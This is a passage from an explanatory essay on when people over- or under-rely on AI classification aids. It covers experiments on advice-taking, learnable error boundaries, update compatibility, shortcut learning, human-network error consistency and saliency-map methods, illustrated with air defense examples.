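Horowitz and Kahn also report that people with a little background in AI switched their answers most often. Their model predicts switching rates of 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as overreliance, but the rates include switches toward both right and wrong answers, so a high rate alone doesn't show that people relied on the advice too much. The average respondent got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and so had little reason to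 keep their first answer.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilian respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials counted and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets rejected right advice in 44% of trials and the civilians in 45%.

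Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less prone to overreliance. The cadets were also much better at recognizing the aircraft, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and people who can recognize the aircraft themselves are harder to mislead. But a regression that adjusted for practice scores still predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice less often than civilians, 8.3% of the time against 18.2%. The cadets may have had some other advantage, but the experiment can't identify it.

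Cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), which Kahn and colleagues regard as a sign of good calibration. That would be true in an army whose test reports are accurate, but in the experiment the description did not predict the adviser's accuracy. Patriot's crews had also received assurances about their system, and those assurances contributed to the problem.

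Respondents may have rejected advice so often partly because they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The 2001 framework by Dzindolet and colleagues reports an effect of order. When students saw the contrast detector's answer first, they erred on 27% of the photographs it got wrong and 13% of those it got right, so overreliance was the larger problem. In other experiments, students gave their own answers first and later chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own answers or the detector's. Of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own.

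### What an operator can do with a warning

In the earlier scoring examples, an operator who doubted the aid could check the track and lose nothing. Most participants in these experiments had only their own judgment to use instead. If the aid is right with probability p on the doubtful cases and the participant with probability q, and all errors are equally bad, overriding the aid improves the expected result only if q is greater than p. Suppose a participant learns that the aid's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% under some condition. A participant who is right 55% of the time in such cases should still accept the aid's answer, so the warning is of no use to them.

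The results for performance may be so mixed, while trust changed more readily, because operators could not always act on what they learned about an aid's errors. Masalonis's controllers knew the tool was weak in free flight, but they still had to find the conflicts there themselves. The volunteers in the route experiment, however, could look up the figures for other routes, and they knew from the card when this was worth the time. People with lens-model information could adjust the aid's answer in a particular direction.

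An air defense crew that doubts a "missile" label needs a similar alternative. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had few alternatives because its communications were poor and it had little time, between less than ten seconds and about a minute, depending on the account.

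## Which error patterns people can learn from experience

The volunteers in the route experiment knew when the tool was unreliable because someone had worked out the pattern and printed it on a card. Often nobody has done that, and operators can find the pattern only by using the aid and noticing when it goes wrong. Bansal and colleagues designed their game, the source of the payoffs for the acceptance threshold, to see which patterns people can find this way.

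### The error boundary

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x, such as a track's measurements, and returns a class h(x). Its error boundary is another function, f, which takes the input together with the classifier's answer and returns "right" or "wrong":

f(x, h(x)) ∈ {right, wrong}

The decision boundary separates the inputs that the classifier labels "friend" from those it labels "missile". Suppose an aid labels everything faster than 250 meters per second a missile, so its decision boundary is at that speed. If all missiles and a few friendly jets fly faster than this, the aid's only errors are labeling those jets missiles. Knowing the decision boundary lets an operator predict the aid's label, but not whether the label is correct.

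An operator can't calculate f, because that requires knowing what each object really is. The operator's mental model is a guess at f based only on features a person can see.

Bansal and colleagues describe an error boundary by its parsimony and stochasticity. A parsimonious boundary takes few words to state. In their notation, a literal is a feature with a particular value, so the condition "small and circle" is one conjunction with two literals. A medical classifier that errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure needs two conjunctions, so its boundary is less parsimonious.

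A boundary is stochastic if the condition separates errors from correct answers only imperfectly. The error rates outside and inside the condition describe how imperfect the separation is. If the separation is perfect, these rates are 0 and 1. If the medical classifier erred on 90% of young patients with low blood pressure and on no other patients, they would be 0 and 0.9.

Errors can look random for several reasons. The outcome may be partly unpredictable, or the classifier may be too simple to fit unusual cases. The operator may also be unable to see a feature that the classifier uses, which can happen with a rule-based aid too. The invented five-condition missile rule mislabels a silent, descending jet only if its course is within 10 degrees of the line to the battery. If the display doesn't show that angle, the operator will see the aid mislabel some of these jets and not others, for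 no visible reason.

### A game with defective objects

In the game, objects move along an assembly line and an aid named Marvin recommends whether to label each one defective. The player can accept the recommendation, which earns 4 cents if it is right and loses 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which supplies the correct answer but earns nothing. The player then sees the result.

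The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not become good at spotting defects themselves and could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin errs. The researchers hired 25 online workers for each version of the game and dropped the quarter with the lowest scores to remove people who were not trying, which left about 19 per version. This probably also removed some workers who tried but failed to learn, so the results describe the better learners.

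On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played. One worker's record shows how. Each object had three visible features, and Marvin erred on every small circle and on nothing else. After accepting wrong advice about a small red circle, the worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then accepted wrong advice about small blue circles several times before learning to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the worker apparently realized that color was irrelevant and made no further errors. Most of the mistakes came before round 45.

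Bansal and colleagues use the term "over-fitted" for the belief that Marvin fails on small *red* circles, because it misses some of the real errors. A belief that Marvin fails on all small objects would be over-generalized. These mistakes have different consequences. If size, shape and color each have two values and all eight kinds of object are equally common, 20 of every 80 objects are small circles.

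| What the worker overrides | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score over 80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circles (correct) | 60 | 0 | 240 cents |
| Small red circles (over-fitted) | 60 | 10 | 80 cents |
| All small objects (over-generalized) | 40 | 0 | 160 cents |
| Nothing | 60 | 20 | −80 cents |

Over-generalizing costs less than over-fitting in the game, because a needless override forgoes only 4 cents while following wrong advice is expensive. A condition that is a little too broad is therefore a reasonable first guess. Outside the game, over-generalizing may be harder to unlearn. An over-fitted belief leads to visible losses, but an operator who always checks a certain kind of track may never review how often the aid was right about it.

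### More conditions and more features

Workers scored higher when a single conjunction described Marvin's errors ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"). The researchers gave some workers equivalent conditions, such as "blue and circle" instead of "red and square", so that an eye-catching feature would not distort the comparison. Scores also generally fell when more features were visible.

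This may be because the number of possible conditions grows quickly with the number of features. With n features of two values each, there are 2n(n − 1) different conditions with two literals. Three features allow 12 such conditions, and ten features allow 180. If the errors follow two of these conditions at once, the number of possible pairs rises from 66 to 16,110. People don't check every possibility, but a worker who has just lost 16 cents has many more explanations to choose from when the object has ten features than when it has three.

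Scores can rise as the description gets longer. With one conjunction and a fixed number of features, they rose as the number of literals increased, because Marvin's errors became more specific. If all kinds of object are equally common, "red" covers half of them and "red, small and square" covers an eighth, so a worker who never discovers the longer condition loses less.

The same arithmetic complicates the comparison between one conjunction and two. "Red and square" covers a quarter of the objects, and "red and square, or small and circle" covers half. Unless the researchers adjusted how often each kind of object appeared, even a worker who knew the condition perfectly would have scored lower in the second version. The lower scores with two conjunctions probably reflect both a pattern that was harder to learn and a worse aid.

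### Errors inside and outside the condition

The researchers then made Marvin's errors less regular. They tested four pairs of error rates, shown in the following table for the example of 80 objects and 20 small circles.

| Error rate outside and inside the condition | Errors on 60 other objects | Errors on 20 small circles | Average result of accepting advice on another object | Average result of accepting advice on a small circle |
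|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 20 | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0 and 0.85 | 0 | 17 | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0 and 0.7 | 0 | 14 | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 0.15 and 0.85 | 9 | 17 | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In the first three versions, where Marvin never erred outside the condition, the share of workers who chose the best action eventually rose to 100%. Learning was harder when Marvin was sometimes right inside the condition. With rates of 0 and 0.7, there were more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers accepted Marvin's correct advice.

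In the last version, the share of correct choices stayed near 50% and hardly improved, although the best policy was the same as in the other three. Outside the condition, workers should accept, which earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average. Inside it, accepting loses 13 cents, so they should override. This policy is simple enough that workers could have followed it from the first round if they had been told it, but they failed to learn it from experience. The scoring method doesn't explain the result either, because the best policy would have been correct 85% of the time even if the researchers had counted a choice as correct only when it turned out well in that round.

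Errors outside the condition did much more damage than correct answers inside it because they prevent a worker from finding the condition by elimination. When every object that Marvin gets wrong is a small circle, any feature that differs between two errors must be irrelevant, and after a few errors only "small" and "circle" are left. This works just as well when Marvin is right about some small circles. But once Marvin also errs on a large square, the errors no longer have a feature in common. In the example, 9 of the 26 errors fall outside the condition. The worker then has to compare error rates, 17 in 20 for small circles against 9 in 60 for other objects, which means remembering the rounds in which Marvin was right as well as the painful errors.

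Workers also had less to gain from the advice in the last version, where someone who pressed "compute" on every object would give up only 60 cents over 80 objects, compared with 240 in the first. This might explain why some workers stopped accepting advice on ordinary objects, but it can't explain why anyone kept accepting it on small circles, where they lost an average of 13 cents each time. An average acceptance rate near 50% could mean that most workers were guessing, or that some accepted nearly everything while others accepted nearly nothing.

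Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers favor classifiers whose errors are regular and simple to describe, even if those classifiers are slightly less accurate. They note that simplicity and regularity can conflict, because a simpler description of the errors may fit them less well. They also suggest a scratchpad that records the errors a user has seen, which might help people cope with a more complicated error boundary. In the last version of the game, a record of correct answers would be just as important, because users can't compare error rates without it.

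### Software updates

What an operator has learned about an aid's errors is valid only for that version of the aid. Suppose an aid classifies 80 of every 100 tracks correctly and gets the other 20, all steeply descending, wrong. Its operator has learned to check the steep descents and accept the rest. If each accepted answer earns one point when right and loses four when wrong, the operator scores 80. An update then raises the aid's accuracy to 85%, but the new version classifies every steep descent correctly and misclassifies 15 of the other 80 tracks. An operator who keeps the old habit now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the score falls to 65 − 60 = 5.

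Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem and showed that such a loss can occur with real players: a more accurate model can lower the performance of the person and the aid together if it makes new errors where the person had learned to trust it. They measure an update's compatibility as

C = (inputs that both versions classify correctly) / (inputs that the old version classified correctly).

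In the example, C is 65/80, or 81%. If the new version instead made all 15 of its errors on steep descents, its accuracy would still be 85% and the operator's old habit would still score 80, but C would be 100%.

Ordinary training doesn't aim for compatibility. It reduces a classifier's loss, a number that grows with its errors on the training examples, whether or not the previous version made the same errors. On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that standard learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty for new errors. For each training example, the new classifier's loss becomes

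ℓ + λD,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, and D equals ℓ if the old version classified the example correctly and zero if it did not. Developers choose λ. At zero, this is ordinary training. At 2, an error on an example that the old version got right counts three times as much as an equally bad error on an example it got wrong. A larger λ generally makes the update more compatible at some cost in accuracy, though the researchers found updates that were both more compatible than usual and still accurate.

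The compatibility score counts all inputs equally, whether or not operators check them. Suppose two updates both score 95%. Operators will hardly notice the first if its new errors fall on tracks they check anyway. But the second could be disastrous if its new errors are all on slow, level tracks, which nobody has checked for years. A developer who knows where operators have learned to trust the aid could penalize errors on those inputs more heavily.

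Editing a rule has more predictable effects than retraining a network. If engineers raise the minimum speed in the invented missile rule from 200 to 500 meters per second, only tracks between those speeds that also meet the other four conditions can change class. These tracks then go to whichever rule comes next, so the engineers have to check that rule too, but they can describe the whole change in a few lines and add it to the crew's card. Retraining a network can change all of its internal numbers, and no group of tracks is certain to keep its old labels. Engineers can run both versions on the same recorded tracks and list every disagreement, but this list has the same limits as any other test of a network.

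In practice, rule-based systems and neural networks may differ less in how much operators must relearn after an update, because developers of rule-based systems seldom change only one limit at a time. A Patriot crew that had learned the error patterns of the 2003 software would have had to relearn many of them with Post-Deployment Build 6. A network's outputs for the same inputs usually stay the same until someone retrains it, so an update is a predictable moment to warn operators that their experience may be out of date.

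### From the game to real aids

The game makes learning easier in several ways. Objects have a few obvious features, errors are frequent, and the player sees the result of each choice at once. The "compute" button quickly gives the right answer every time. An air defense operator has none of these advantages, except perhaps in a simulator. But the game may be harder than real work in one respect, because its conditions are arbitrary, while an operator who knows that ridges clutter radar has some idea where to look for errors.

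Other experiments suggest that people sometimes look for a broader pattern than "small circles". In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, participants worked with an AI system on two unrelated tasks, and the system gave the best possible predictions on either both tasks or only one. Its performance on one task affected whether they relied on it for the other. Some people who were right to hand over a task they were skilled at relied on the system less appropriately when it made systematic errors in the other task. In air defense, this would be like doubting an aid's "friend" labels because it had confused two types of missile. But people who handed over the task outside their expertise relied on the system more appropriately when it made errors in the task they were skilled at.

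People may also respond mainly to how many errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants could use an AI system to make diagrams. The system erred 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. Participants used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The researchers left it to later work to test whether it matters how easily people can learn the error pattern. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Seven years after the Marvin experiments, few studies have directly tested their results on parsimony and stochasticity in realistic tasks.

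An experiment with sonar images comes closer to military work and shows what can happen when people get no feedback. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people from a Canadian university, most of them around 20 years old, to find mines in images of the seafloor. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it took for a mine. It was right on 83 of every 100 images throughout, but the researchers changed which errors it made:

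| Setting | False alarms on 50 images without a mine | Misses on 50 images with a mine | How often a rectangle was right | How often no rectangle was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

The error boundary here involves the aid's answer, which is always visible. A participant who knew the pattern should have rechecked images without a rectangle under the first setting and images with one under the second. But participants received feedback on their answers only during an initial practice block without the aid. Knocton and colleagues told half of them the false-alarm rate before each block with the aid. The others became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, even though they had more reason to doubt its rectangles. The informed participants kept a steadier standard for reporting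 mines and trusted the aid more.

The informed participants were no better than the others at telling mines from harmless objects. Both groups improved with practice, from 70% right in their first block without the aid to 84% in their second. With the aid, they were right 81% to 82% of the time, no better than in that second block. Practiced participants were about as accurate as the aid, so even a perfect understanding of its errors might have helped them only a little.

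Most studies of people working with AI give them little opportunity to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 such studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* and found that only ten gave any participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 trials. The worker who learned about small circles was still making mistakes after 30 rounds, even with a perfectly regular pattern and immediate feedback. Researchers who stop a study at that point may conclude that people can't learn when to rely on an aid, even though the participants just haven't had enough time.

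Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI to that of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did 0.17 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.12 better with it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and none of the studies gave feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Three studies with data on individual trials are more informative here. Their participants learned over time to side with an AI that was better than they were, but only if they could see something that indicated when it was better. This fits the results of the game, where every version gave plenty of feedback, but the feedback did little good once errors also occurred outside the condition.

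A Patriot crew could not have learned much from wartime experience. US Patriot units carried out a total of 11 engagements in 2003, about a quarter of the number of rounds that one worker needed to learn about small circles. A simulator could give each crew hundreds of tracks with immediate feedback, but it would have to run the same software version as the real system and include the kinds of tracks that the real system gets wrong. If the simulator assigned errors at random or left them out, crews would learn the wrong error boundary.

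## Why a neural network's errors are hard to state as conditions

Every version of the Marvin game had a condition that players could see and name, such as "small and circle", even when some errors fell outside it. A neural network's errors can be just as regular, but the condition that separates them from its correct answers may involve patterns that operators have no name for.

### From a photograph to a label

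Suppose an aid labels vehicles in aerial photographs as "launcher" (a vehicle that carries missiles) or "truck". The computer stores each photograph as a grid of brightness values from 0 for black to 255 for white. The network's first layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the photograph. At each position, it multiplies the brightness values by the weights and adds the products. A filter with the weights −1 and 1 subtracts each pixel from its neighbor on the right. The result is 160 where a pixel of 40 has a pixel of 200 on its right, and zero where brightness is uniform, so this filter detects one kind of edge.

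The network has many such filters. It typically sets negative results to zero and passes the rest to the next layer, whose filters combine edges into corners and textures. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, called features. The last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. ResNet-50, an image classifier that researchers often compare with people, has 50 layers and about 25 million weights.

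Training sets these weights without anyone programming the network to measure, say, a launch tube. Training favors any feature that helps predict the labels, whatever the reason.

### Shortcuts

Suppose the engineers photographed their launchers at a desert test range and their trucks on paved roads. For simplicity, suppose also that the trained network's output depends on only two features, T and S, each between 0 and 1. T is high when brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel around the vehicle, as it does on sand. S is high when the vehicle carries a long tube. The aid labels the vehicle "launcher" if T + S is more than 0.75.

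| Photograph | T | S | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher on sand | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Launcher |
| Truck on a road | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Truck |
| Launcher on a road | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Launcher |
| Truck on sand | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | Launcher (wrong) |

The training photographs contain only the first two kinds. If the engineers set aside the test photographs from the same collection, those also contain only the first two kinds, and the aid makes no errors on the test. It starts to make errors when a unit takes it to a region where trucks park on sand. T is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to what the object is.

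Real networks do this too. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Knowing the hospital system helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has many more cases than another, even though it is not a feature of the patient's lungs.

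### Representation mismatch

"Trucks on sand" is short enough for an operator's card but inaccurate, because T measures brightness differences between neighboring pixels. Gravel and a noisy camera also produce these differences, and wet sand mostly doesn't. When S is 0.2, a truck gets the wrong label whenever T is above 0.55. Two photographs of the same truck, taken a second apart, could have T values of 0.54 and 0.56 and get different labels, even though they would look identical to the operator.

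Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch, meaning that the person's mental model uses different features from the classifier's. With the invented missile rule, engineers could fix the mismatch by adding the track's angle to the display. The operator of the launcher aid already has the whole photograph, so engineers can't fix that mismatch by showing more of the input.

Suppose a region has 60 launchers, 30 on sand and 30 on roads, and 100 trucks, 40 on sand and 60 on roads. T is above 0.55 for 60% of the vehicles on sand and 10% of those on roads. The aid labels every launcher correctly (S is always 0.8) and mislabels exactly the trucks whose T is above 0.55. These errors are not random, but an operator who compares sand with roads finds that the aid mislabels 24 of the 40 trucks on sand (60%) and six of the 60 on roads (10%). These error rates are similar to those in the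 version of the Marvin game that workers failed to learn.

The aid produces 90 "launcher" labels, of which 60 are right. With the earlier payoffs of one point gained for accepting a right label and four lost for accepting a wrong one, the operator's score depends on which condition the operator can use:

| "Launcher" labels the operator accepts | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 30 | −60 |
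| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Those on roads | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Those with T of 0.55 or less | 39 | 0 | 39 |

The condition the operator can see is worth six points, while the one the aid's errors really follow is worth 39. In this example, engineers could display T beside the photograph, but a real network has thousands of features. Many have no simple description, and a feature may matter only in combination with others.

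### Whether networks and people err on the same images

An operator who can't name the conditions under which the network errs might instead doubt the aid whenever an image is hard to make out. This works only if the network tends to err on the same images that the operator finds hard.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in another paper called *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to measure this. They count how often two observers are both right or both wrong about the same image, and correct for the agreement that chance would produce:

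κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

A κ of zero means that they share no more errors than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means that they err on exactly the same images.

Suppose an operator and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly, so c_exp is 0.68. The following table compares unrelated errors with largely shared ones.

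| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| Only the network wrong | 16 | 5 |
| Only the operator wrong | 16 | 5 |
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Network's error rate on images the operator gets wrong | 20% | 75% |
| Network's error rate on images the operator gets right | 20% | 6% |

When error consistency (κ) between the operator and the network is 0.69, the operator's difficulty with an image is a good warning that the network may be wrong. When κ is zero, it gives no warning, because the network errs equally often on images the operator finds easy and hard. However, low consistency helps if the operator has time to examine each image independently. With κ at zero, the operator correctly classifies 16 of the 20 images the network gets wrong, compared with only five when κ is 0.69. Errors that are hard to predict may therefore be easier to catch, though a crew with ten seconds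 may not have time to examine the image.

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Some of their images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these images, agreement in errors (κ) was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and the network ResNet-50. Networks' errors agreed far more with each other. κ was 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, so a second network may be a poor check on the first.

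Newer networks still err differently from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of more recent vision models on distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes data from people and models that classified distorted photographs, grouping the distortions by how much they reduced human accuracy. Models trained on images together with text came closest to human error patterns overall. Convolutional networks, the type described above, agreed with people fairly well under moderate distortion, but their consistency with people fell almost to zero under heavy blur and noise. No model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

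Part of the gap arises because κ depends on accuracy. If a network misclassifies one image in 100 and a person misclassifies 20, κ is only 0.08 even when the network's one error is among the person's 20. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's error consistency with people necessarily approaches zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes low values in earlier work at least partly to differences in accuracy. A low κ for a very accurate aid is therefore weak evidence that its errors are unlike people's. Xu and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because they held human difficulty roughly constant and also examined which wrong answers people and models gave. But all these images showed everyday objects, so the values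 may differ for radar tracks or tumors.

### What people expect instead

Before people have used an AI system, their mental models of it are based mostly on prior beliefs, according to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. One such belief seems to be that a classifier will give the same answer they would.

In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict ResNet-50's answers. Participants saw a photograph with two possible labels and chose the one they thought the network had given. For example, the network had labeled a photograph of a barn "flagpole". The 76 participants who received no explanations made about 150 predictions each, without feedback. They predicted 85% of the network's correct answers but only 33% of its errors. Because the researchers had chosen twice as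 many errors as correct answers, these participants were right about half the time overall, no better than chance.

When the categories were familiar, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers but worse at predicting its errors. Yang and colleagues conclude that people project their own beliefs onto the classifier. For example, someone who can easily tell a barn from a flagpole expects the classifier to tell them apart too.

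Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, present a mathematical model in which people predict a network's answer by starting from their own and revising it when they see an explanation. In their experiment, 41 participants who saw no explanations predicted that the network would choose the true label on 73% of trials, although it had classified only 30 of the 89 images correctly.

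I think these results show that people predict that the network will give the answer they would give themselves, but not why. A participant might believe that the network perceives images as people do, or that it is usually right. Either belief leads to choosing the label that looks true, and either would produce the effect of familiarity, because people who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart will sometimes pick the wrong one. The difference matters to an operator because someone who believes the network perceives images as people do will doubt the aid on blurry images, while someone who thinks it is always right will doubt it on none.

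The participants also had reason to expect correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks of this kind sorted ordinary photographs into 16 broad categories with about 96% accuracy, roughly the same as people. The participants were poor at predicting errors partly because the researchers had selected so many cases where the network was wrong.

If people expect machines to fail where people would, an error on an easy task should surprise them more than an error on a hard one. Two earlier studies cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* found that people judged a system less accurate after errors on easy tasks than after errors on hard ones. The paper's own diagram experiment, described earlier, found no significant difference in how much people relied on the tool. Participants, who were US adults recruited online, bid money to use the tool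 on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones.

This is some evidence against a strong effect on reliance, but it is weaker than it seems. Participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall further after easy errors. The main comparison averaged each person's bids over eight new diagrams of varying difficulty. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams could have bid low on those and high on the others, as calibrated reliance requires, and the average would not show this. The study also used a diagram-drawing tool, not a classifier.

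Such studies are difficult to compare because some ask people to predict an answer, others ask for a rating and others record a bid. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, describes research on mental models as fragmented in its concepts and varied in its methods.

### When the setting changes

Distribution shift, such as the move from the test range to a region with trucks on sand, makes shortcuts fail. An operator who noticed the shift could rely on the aid less. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that participants instead relied on a learned model more when the cases differed from its training data than when they resembled it. Making participants aware that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their overreliance, but letting them view charts of the data and of the model's performance did not seem to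 help.

Operators are sometimes right to rely more on the model in unusual cases. If people also find those cases harder, their own accuracy may fall by more than the model's, and then they should accept more of its advice. Whether this happens depends on how the cases are unusual. Xu and colleagues found that human accuracy was more stable than model accuracy across different distortions, and that people often outperformed the models under heavy blur. An operator with a badly blurred photograph would therefore often do better to rely on their own judgment.

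Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples*, compared familiar and unfamiliar data across three prediction tasks. People assisted by a model generally did worse than the model alone on familiar data, and the gap was smaller on unfamiliar data. People may have caught some of the model's additional errors, but the gap could also have shrunk simply because the model got worse. Both studies recruited online workers. A trained operator may know more about what is normal in a sector but have no way of knowing what the training data contained.

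### Errors that people can name

A training procedure can produce a decision tree instead of a large network. A decision tree is a short series of questions with limits fitted to the data. Training on 50,000 past tracks might produce the rule "missile if faster than 410 meters per second and descending more steeply than 12 degrees". An operator can read this as easily as a rule that an engineer wrote. A small tree can also contain a shortcut, such as checking whether the track came from the northeast, but the shortcut is visible and somebody is likely to object to it.

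Small models suit radar tracks better than photographs because a track consists of a few measurements that each mean something to the operator, such as speed and altitude. The brightness of a single pixel has no such meaning, so an image classifier has to build its own features from many pixels. Representation mismatch arises because those features need not correspond to concepts the operator uses.

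Some errors of large image networks do cluster in ways that people can name. They cluster in heavily blurred images, which an operator can recognize at a glance, and in certain categories. Yang and colleagues' 2021 experiment suggests that people and ResNet-50 confuse many of the same categories, so a person could reasonably doubt the network's choice between two similar terriers. Knowing the category didn't help when the network misclassified an image in a category it usually got right, which is the kind of error people are least likely to expect.

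A named condition is useful if it matches closely enough the condition under which the network actually errs. In the launcher example, suppose the aid mislabeled 38 of the 40 trucks on sand and only one of the 60 on roads. Accepting the "launcher" labels on roads and checking those on sand would then score 26 points instead of six. The operator's card would be the same in both cases, so the operator could learn how useful the card was only from a count of the aid's errors on photographs from the region.

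## How saliency maps are computed and whether they reveal errors

When the launcher aid mislabels a truck on sand, the operator sees the photograph and the wrong label but not the cause. A saliency map might reveal the cause. It is a heat map, usually laid over the image, of the parts of the input that most influenced the network's output. If the map mostly highlights the sand, the operator seems to have a reason to reject the label. But maps can help operators detect errors only if the maps for wrong labels tend to differ from those for right ones.

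### Plain gradients

A saliency map describes the network's score for one class. The simplest map shows how sensitive this score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated it for gray images as

Mᵢⱼ = |∂y/∂xᵢⱼ|

where y is the score and xᵢⱼ is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. The derivative ∂y/∂xᵢⱼ is the change in the score per unit of brightness when only that pixel changes, and only slightly. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a pixel is hot whether brightening it would raise the score or lower it.

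If the score were a weighted sum such as y = 3x₁ − x₂, the map would be 3 at the first pixel and 1 at the second in every image. In a real network, the derivatives differ from image to image. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) say the resulting maps are often noisy and unstable. They show for a one-layer network that a small change in the image can change the map a lot if the score curves sharply near that image.

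A gradient-based saliency map can also show an important input as unimportant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the map assigns x no importance, even though changing x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

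### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, which for photographs is often a black image. The heat on pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂y(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the image changes from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along the way, and the method multiplies it by the total change in the pixel. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, the whole rise in the score. For any image, the values the method assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's.

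Methods can still divide that difference in different ways. If the score is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0, integrated gradients attributes the whole score to the first input. The Shapley method attributes half to each, because it changes the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect over every order. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result to the other.

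### Grad-CAM and a map worked out by hand

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's last feature maps instead of its pixels. A feature map is a coarse grid that records how strong one feature is in each part of the image. Each feature map k gets a weight

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

and the heat in each cell is

Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the strength of feature k in the cell and Z is the number of cells. Setting negative sums to zero removes the cells that count against the class.

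The launcher aid's rule amounts to computing a score, y = T + S − 0.75, where T is for texture and S is for a long tube, and applying the label "launcher" whenever y is positive. Suppose T and S are averages over a grid of four cells, and a truck on sand fills the bottom right cell.

| Cell | Texture | Tube | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Top right | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bottom left | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
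| Bottom right (truck) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
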